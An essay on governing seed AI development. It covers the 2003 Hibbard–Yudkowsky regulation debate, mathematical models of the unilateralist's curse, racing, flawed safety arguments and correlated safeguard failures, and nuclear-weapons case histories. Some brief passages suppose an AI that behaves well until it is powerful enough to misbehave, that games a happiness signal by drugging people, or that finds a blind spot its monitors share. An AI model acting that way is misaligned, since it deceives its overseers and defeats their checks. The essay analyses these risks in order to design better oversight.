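# Governance of Seed AI Development: Organisational Error, Institutional Checks and Staged Release

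## What a seed AI is and who was to check its makers

A seed AI is an AI system that can improve its own design or build a more capable successor. The resulting system may then do the same, and so on, in a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process runs fast or far, a mistake by the organisation that started it may be hard to correct. The governance of seed AI development aims to catch such mistakes while people can still correct them.

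The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, defines the term more narrowly as a general AI that keeps rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Yudkowsky's broader definition is more useful for governance, because a system that designs its successor raises much the same problems as one that edits itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the types of self-improving software and the computational limits on them.

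The underlying argument goes back at least to 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the British mathematician, who argued that year that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

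### Why so much depends on the developer

Yudkowsky thought that the makers of a seed AI, unlike most software companies, might not get the chance to fix faults discovered after release. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

Yudkowsky used a bridge as an example. A cautious forecaster of toll revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious AI forecaster assumes that improvement will take months or years and that someone can shut down a first version that goes wrong. Cautious developers, by contrast, plan for a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours and for a first version with no unrecoverable errors. His phrase for this was "Get it right the first time". He also believed that the fast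 scenario was the most likely, but a reader can accept the engineering advice without accepting that claim.

Early errors in a seed AI are serious partly because the system can copy them into later versions of itself. A seed AI that understands its own goals can rewrite them, so Yudkowsky argues that a programmer's correction lasts through later rounds of self-improvement only if the system's own beliefs support it. By the same reasoning, a system that does not recognise a flaw in its goals has no reason to leave it out of the next version.

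The other is time, which depends on rival projects as well as the speed of the machine. Yudkowsky considered a "controlled ascent", roughly a takeoff that the developers deliberately hold back, but he wanted it to be quick compared with the gaps between competing projects so that a less careful project would not overtake the careful one. A developer with a short lead would therefore have to make its most important judgements in a hurry.

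Yudkowsky regarded programmer error as nearly certain. His remedy was mostly to design the AI so that it could notice and repair its makers' mistakes. This did not settle who should check the makers, and he and Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed sharply about that in May 2003.

### The Hibbard–Yudkowsky exchange

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued against regulation. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to solve the safety problem. A committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible. He expected those to be "unbreakable" commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such commands would not work. He thought a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but it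 would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects.

Yudkowsky also argued that a law cannot make programmers understand modularity, only write code that looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a safety law that both guaranteed a safe AI and could be objectively checked by a court. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge how well a project was doing.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful systems and give them their owners' values, which were profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He expected the machines that mattered to cost five billion dollars rather than five thousand. Individual researchers' good intentions would matter little, because wealthy organisations would hire the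 researchers, buy their work or seize it. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, including an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments restrain the makers of dangerous cars and household chemicals.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to two mailing lists the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) answered that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He feared that an AI would not do what its developer thought it would. He considered it pointless to fight over whose values to install if nobody knew how to install any. He could imagine safety rules that someone without deep understanding could follow, but he could not write them. He knew of no guidelines that would protect a project whose researchers could not have written the same guidelines themselves.

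He also rejected six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard, including that AI systems are merely tools, that no rapid self-improvement will occur, that AI morality is an easy problem, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) denied making most of these assumptions. He said he had never claimed that safe AI was easy or that regulation would make it certain. But he defended relying on government workers to inspect designs, arguing that society already expects them to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants.

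Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no proponent of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he drafted one on 29 May.

Hibbard's rule covered any machine that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine must start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, the quantity that a learning system tries to increase. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, about 25 times the speed of the large computing centre that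 was his example of where machine intelligence would first appear. People could apply to exempt harmless learning programs above the threshold, subject to inspection.

For enforcement he offered two versions:

- In the strict one, only a government project, on the model of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, could develop learning machines above the threshold. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and police would cultivate informers among the small population of expert designers.
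- In the looser one, the government could also license outside projects. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would carry the burden of proving that they complied.

International treaties, with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would extend the scheme abroad.

Yudkowsky objected to the content of the rule. A machine that seeks the outward signs of happiness could get them by drugging people, or by replacing them with enormous numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. Worse, the rule would seem to work while the AI lacked the power to do this or calculated that it would lose the fight. In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows, and he cited Hibbard's proposal as an example of the fatal mistakes that democracy would make.

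Hibbard replied that this described a stupid machine. An intelligent one, he argued, would model the world and learn that human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a complex love of its mother. He added that Yudkowsky could raise the same objection to any measurable definition of values, and that leaving values undefined gave unscrupulous developers a loophole.

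Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the draft rule. A machine may understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signal it was built to pursue, and Hibbard does not explain in his answer why understanding would change the goal. But the objection does not apply to the rest of the proposal. A government could use the threshold, the licences and the inspectors inside design teams to enforce a better standard than smiling faces, if someone found one.

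Yudkowsky's own alternative also has a flaw, which he had already described himself. In 2001 he wrote that growing computing power would eventually make AI much easier to build but no easier to build safely. In 2003 he warned that people with enough computing power might produce AI by brute force, without really understanding it. If so, leading the field is weak evidence that a builder can handle the safety problem, and the most capable builders may need checking as much as anyone.

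Ben Goertzel, another AI developer on the mailing list, thought that the two men were assuming different speeds of AI development. He argued that regulation and careful peer review would have time to matter if true AI arrived gradually, but mostly would not if a radical design insight set off a hard takeoff. He expected something in between, which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard, who quoted Goertzel's point at the start of a long reply on 26 May, agreed that timing mattered, but expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and very rapid improvement. In 2003 he even thought that immediate regulation would be counterproductive, because no project was close to real intelligence.

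Goertzel's point answers much of the question, though probably not all of it. Slow improvement gives inspectors more time, but that helps only if the evidence they gather is informative. A machine that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave would produce years of reassuring but misleading evidence. Checks are still possible if improvement is fast, but they have to work before the process starts.

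The two never resolved the matter. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the institute still discounted politics, and predicted that the US government would take over any small group that succeeded. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce a safe design except through government, unless the institute meant to take over the world before governments could react. Later writers also disagreed about regulation. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards like those that oversee medical research, McGinnis wanted governments to fund safe AI and leave development unregulated, and Kaushal and Nolan warned that regulation gives a speed advantage to whoever evades it.

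### Misjudgement, and the checks on it

Hibbard worried mainly about developers' motives, while Yudkowsky worried mainly about their mistakes. A malicious developer intends harm, whereas misuse occurs when an outsider gets hold of the system and does harm with it. A developer that misjudges intends no catastrophe but is wrong, perhaps about something that others in the organisation could have pointed out. Misjudgement and selfishness can be hard to separate. Hibbard noted that even a well-meaning institution may compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons, and an organisation that profits from believing its system is safe is more likely to believe it.

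Some misjudgements are about facts. Hibbard's threshold was a guess about how much computing power intelligence requires, and he conceded that some project might reach human level with 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his figure. Inspectors would then be watching the wrong machines. Other errors are about goals. Developers may know exactly what their system can do and still have given it an aim they did not intend, as with the mannequins. Errors of procedure are flaws in how the organisation makes decisions, such as allowing one person to go ahead alone or stopping testing because the launch date has arrived.

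Better measurement can correct a factual mistake, but a mistaken goal may pass every test until the system is powerful. Procedural failures are often the easiest for an outsider to find, because they tend to leave evidence in meeting minutes and emails.

An organisation can exceed its own oversight in two ways. Its leaders may bypass the bodies meant to check them, as when a chief executive releases a system before the safety committee has ruled on it. Even if everyone obeys the rules, its AI systems may do more than its people can follow, judge or stop, as when AI agents change a training program faster than engineers can read the changes.

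Either can also happen without a public release. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, for example to do AI research. For a seed AI, internal deployment is the use that matters, so a check that begins at public release comes too late.

The available checks on a frontier developer, meaning a company or state body that builds AI at or near the highest capability yet reached, fall into four families:

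- internal bodies, such as boards and safety committees with the power to delay or refuse a step;
- outside evaluators, who test systems or examine how a company works, sometimes from inside it as Hibbard's inspectors would have done;
- law, which can impose duties, licences and penalties that a company cannot waive for itself;
- stages, in which a developer builds or releases a system step by step and decides at each step whether to go on.

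Today's AI research agents partly fit Yudkowsky's 2001 picture of a seed AI. They write code and run experiments that go into the next generation of models, and their reasoning is hard enough to inspect that they resemble the opaque minds he told engineers to plan for. But he imagined a single program redesigning its own architecture, while these agents are many copies of trained models and mostly contribute to a successor instead of rewriting themselves. Producing that successor still takes large data centres, long training runs and people who choose what to attempt. The agents are not seed AIs on LessWrong's narrow definition, but they may be an early and incomplete form on the wider one, depending on how much of the work and decision-making people still do.

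## Mathematical models of a developer's misjudgement

Four simple mathematical models describe how a developer that means well and reasons carefully can still launch a system it should have held back. In one, several developers judge the same launch separately and the most optimistic goes ahead. The others deal with races between developers, safety arguments that contain a hidden flaw, and safeguards that fail together. Each gives the probability of a bad outcome from a few assumed numbers, so a reader can change an assumption and see how much the result changes.

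### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that each of five developers could launch a seed AI, and that a single launch would affect everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful launch is then too likely, even if all five care only about the common good. Some developers overestimate the value of the launch and others underestimate it, and the one with the highest estimate determines whether it happens. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise whenever any one of several parties can act alone on its own judgement. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and overpay.

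In the model a launch has a true value V, which is negative if the launch does more harm than good. Each of N developers estimates V with an independent random error, and approves if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. For a harmful launch, the probability p that a given developer approves and the probability P that at least one approves are:

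p = 1 − F(−V)

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a developer approves only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. With five developers, the probability that at least one approves is 0.58. If they voted and followed the majority, the probability of a launch would be 0.03.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI companies, which read the same research, run similar tests and hire from one another. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, they tend to err together, so the probability that at least one approves falls to 0.41. But the probability that a majority approves rises to 0.11, because correct developers are less likely to outvote mistaken ones. With perfect correlation, the five would act as one, and both figures would be 0.16. Bostrom, Sandberg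 and Douglas (2013) noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. In this example, it still does better than a single developer when the correlation is 0.5.

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite risk, that one of them will block a beneficial launch. If a launch has a true value of +1, each of the five developers has a 0.16 probability of wrongly rejecting it, so the probability that at least one blocks it is 0.58.

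| Who must approve | Harmful launch (−1) goes ahead, independent errors | Same, correlation 0.5 | Beneficial launch (+1) blocked, independent errors | Same, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| A majority | 3% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| All five | 0.01% | 1.5% | 58% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Although the table is symmetric, the two errors may not be equally bad, because developers can reconsider a launch they blocked but may not be able to undo a seed AI they started. This favours requiring more than a simple majority to launch, though a veto could also block a safer system or a repair to a dangerous one.

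Developers could also correct for the curse without a vote. Each could ask what the launch would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for launches whose values are normally distributed around zero with the same spread as the errors. It is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four, instead of zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the common belief that the curse affects all agents, arguing that agents who know they are fallible act conservatively. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that perfectly rational parties could manage the curse, but doubted that people could do the calculation in practice. A company would need to know how many rivals face the same choice and how large their errors are.

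*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a harder objection, based on history. It cites Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that it is unclear whether deferring to the group would have made history better. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority in the past. As an example of a failure, they cited Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits became a major pest.

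In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics but argued that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and said all three conditions applied to future AI. This seems a good answer to the historical objection. Society could absorb most of the failures of past mavericks, so their record is weak evidence about a launch that nobody can reverse.

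The basic model also leaves out optimism and profit. The 2013 version noted that if errors lean towards optimism, even a single party may approve a very harmful project. Voting offers little protection when the developers share this bias. If all five overrate the launch by half a standard deviation, the probability that a majority approves rises from 0.03 to 0.17.

### Racing to finish first

Competing developers have another reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

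The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by skipping them. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and the cut makes those wins riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance when:

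s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, so it rises with the number of teams, n, and the enmity between them, e. When a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

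These are the probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams can see when a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that knows nothing can weigh only the average chance that a cut will be decisive. A team that sees a rival close behind has much more to gain from the cut. However, public information can be safer than private information when both µ and e are low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

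The finding about information may not apply to a race that lasts for years, because the teams in that model choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (holding back until safety knowledge catches up) are both stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

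In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its internal capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This makes breaking a tacit truce more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) had already found that less timely information leads firms to push the technology further into danger. That earlier model also depended on each firm knowing that the other was rational.

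The newer mathematical models probably describe today's AI companies better, because these companies watch one another's releases and adjust over years. The 2013 result may still matter at the end of a race, if one last decision to proceed leaves rivals no time to respond. Internal deployment is a particular problem in the newer models because rivals cannot easily see it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify how much racing speeds up AI development. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. They compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the prospects of all three. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If all three followed the common rule that served them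 best jointly, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, though, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. The labs' impatience and disregard for the danger to others account for only 0.0075 of the reduction they give up. Gan attributes the rest to the contest, so the size of the contest's effect depends on how fast labs are assumed to race, and nobody measured it. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumptions.

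Openness has a different effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its research findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that is best for all of them together. This is a stronger kind of openness than a rule that makes companies disclose test scores, which would show rivals each other's progress without removing the reward for winning the race.

People may not race as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices, whereas in the 2013 model's public-information case, a leader with a close rival cuts safety. A game with small stakes cannot show which pattern holds in an AI company, but a regulator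 who watched only the leader might miss a more reckless competitor.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Even without rivals, a developer can trust a mistaken argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If it concludes that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the full risk with a standard rule of probability:

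P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, so P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound and P(X|not A) is the risk if it is flawed. Suppose the claimed risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term, P(X|not A)P(not A), is then one in a million, which makes the real risk about a thousand times the claimed one.

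Ord and colleagues thought a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw was optimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retraction catches only some errors. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right.

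A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation, and checking the arithmetic exposes only flaws in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. The same three kinds of flaw were possible in the wartime analysis of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

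Particle accelerators provided the main test case. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, over a million times the claimed risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but the episode showed that experts could miss a flaw in an important safety argument.

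*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that must judge risky experiments. It cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that low, it matters much less than the chance that someone made a mistake.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows P(X|not A). If the risk in the flawed case is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. Someone who wants a particular answer can pick the number that gives it. Ord and colleagues admitted that this term was the hardest to estimate, but said that anyone who claims it is small must justify the claim. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a one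 in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the risk in the flawed case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed its own argument.

They also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answered that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the pencil objection has little force for AI, because the disaster probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

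That reply also limits the formula's usefulness. If a developer already admits a 10% risk, a one in a thousand chance of error changes very little. The correction is large again if AI safety arguments are much less reliable than arguments in physics. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is. The total risk is then 2.9%, almost three times the stated figure.

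A second argument can reduce this risk. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the two fail independently, both are flawed only once in a million cases. But if a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, both fail about once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often. Ord and colleagues praised the later black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider because it used separate arguments, so that if one failed, another could still hold. They also recommended that one team try to show that a project is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally.

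### Safeguards that fail together

The same problem arises when a developer relies on several layers of checks. Suppose that internal review, automated monitoring and outside testing each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The true rate can be far higher if the checks share a weakness that makes them fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

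Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor method. Beta, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, with vibration, miscalibration and poor maintenance among its examples. If n checks each miss a fault with probability q, the probability that all of them miss it is roughly:

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

With three checks, q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 1% and the independent part is 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The checks together miss about 1.1% of faults, roughly eleven times as many as three independent checks would miss. Adding seven more checks of the same kind would only lower the miss rate to 1%, while keeping the original three and halving the shared part would lower it to about 0.6%. A developer in this position gains more from making its checks different than from adding more of the same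 kind.

The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later sponsored a standard approach, set out in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988). When inspectors find a fault in one component, the NRC also raises the estimated chance that the same deficiency has affected its backups. In the NRC's experience, this increase often makes the finding substantially more serious.

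An AI developer's safeguards can fail together. Three review teams may rely on the same test results, and AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would give no extra protection.

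The beta-factor method is crude, however. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the method assumes a common cause disables every component in the group, whereas a real weakness may defeat only two checks out of three. The method also assumes that faults are accidental. An AI system that searched for a way past its monitors could find a gap they share, and would then get past them far more than 1% of the time.

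Testing each check separately cannot reveal whether the checks miss the same faults. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous faults. Together they miss 0.1% of faults if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones. Separate tests would show a 10% miss rate for each check in both cases, so the developer has to run the same faults through all three checks and count how often they all fail.

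### The numbers nobody has measured

The calculations above follow from their assumed inputs, but nobody knows the right values for a seed AI. In the five-developer example of the unilateralist's curse, halving the standard deviation of the developers' errors lowers the probability that at least one developer launches from 58% to 11%, and doubling it raises the probability to 84%. Calculating that standard deviation would require a record of AI companies' estimates of the value of launches alongside the true values, and no one has such a record. It would also mostly cover approved launches, because companies rarely find out what would have followed from the launches they reject.

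Correlations are even harder to measure. When two companies agree, they may both be right or share an error, and an observer cannot tell which from their agreement alone. Even nuclear engineers, who have studied common-cause failures for decades, have had to estimate β from sparse records of dissimilar plants. Frontier developers change their models and safeguards every few months, so figures from one generation may not hold for the next. A company can plant known faults in its own systems and count how many escape every check, but it can only plant faults that someone has thought of, and those are probably easier to catch than faults nobody expects.

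## Historical cases: weapons scientists, NASA and Boeing

Nobody can measure how often an AI company's safety judgements will be wrong, but other organisations have made similarly serious judgements and left detailed records. US nuclear weapons scientists made two calculations about unprecedented explosions, one right and one badly wrong. NASA twice lost a space shuttle to a fault it had known about for years, and Boeing sold an airliner with a flaw that one of its own engineers had asked about.

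### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to study possible bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, at his holiday home in Michigan. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

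Accounts differ on how firmly the physicists then settled the question. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), new calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible, and that it had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Wiescher and Langanke write that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low, but that the physicists could not strictly rule out a runaway reaction because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

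According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Emil Konopinski had shown that ignition could not happen by the time of the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, and Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on ignition a few hours before the test. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller did not write down the full argument until 1946, in the secret Los Alamos report LA-602.

The argument compares how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air with how fast hot electrons cool it by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the cooling. Since they lacked measurements, the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that every fusion releases the largest possible energy, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).

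The ratio of energy lost to energy gained, called the "safety factor", stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Even to reach that margin, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. This would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material if all the energy went into the air, and in practice at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The paper's abstract, partly quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the size of a sufficient bomb as more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with a bomb that large, collisions between light and electrons in the fireball would drain away more energy.

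The three still mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they asked for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Nobody outside the weapons programme reviewed any of this before Trinity. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which left them open to motivated thinking. Better checks came later, and all of them supported the conclusion:

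- In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. The rates turned out lower than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.
- Gregory Breit, whom the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation credits with checking the danger, wrote a report on atmospheric ignition for Oak Ridge in 1952.
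- In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with a 375-megaton explosion and a fusion rate well above the already exaggerated one. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

Outside physicists could not read LA-602 until the government declassified it, in 1973 according to Batzel and in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

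The project also had no agreed limit on the risk it would accept. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a number. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe answered that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. If Compton did use that limit, he was prepared to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives from a world population of some 2.4 billion, almost none of whom had been consulted. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment.

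Ord suggests two checks that would have been possible even in secret. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group could have analysed the problem from scratch. The wartime record supports using a separate group. American scientists spent two years on a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, until the British told them why it would fail. The British wrongly dismissed graphite as a reactor material until the Americans corrected them. German scientists made the same mistake about graphite and never discovered it, with no partner to correct them.

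### Castle Bravo

The same weapons community produced Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb whose designers left lithium-7 out of their model, and tested it on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives six to seven.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, in which 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. Neutrons split lithium-6 and produce tritium, which fuses easily. The fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, producing more tritium. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Nobody appears to have questioned leaving lithium-7 out of the calculations before the test.

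Ord concludes that the earlier, correct calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere deserves less credit than it usually gets. The designers of Castle Bravo had worked longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, yet they made a major error. For a risk to all of humanity, he argues, the chance of such an error should be below 1%. The formula for flawed safety arguments was meant for this situation.

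The comparison seems fair as a warning about experts' confidence, but the two calculations had different aims. Konopinski's group wanted an upper limit on the danger and made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were uncertain, so most of their possible mistakes would have overstated the danger. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted the most likely yield, and leaving out a reaction could only make their estimate too low. A reviewer can check for this difference without redoing the physics by asking whether each assumption, if wrong, would make the result too high or too low.

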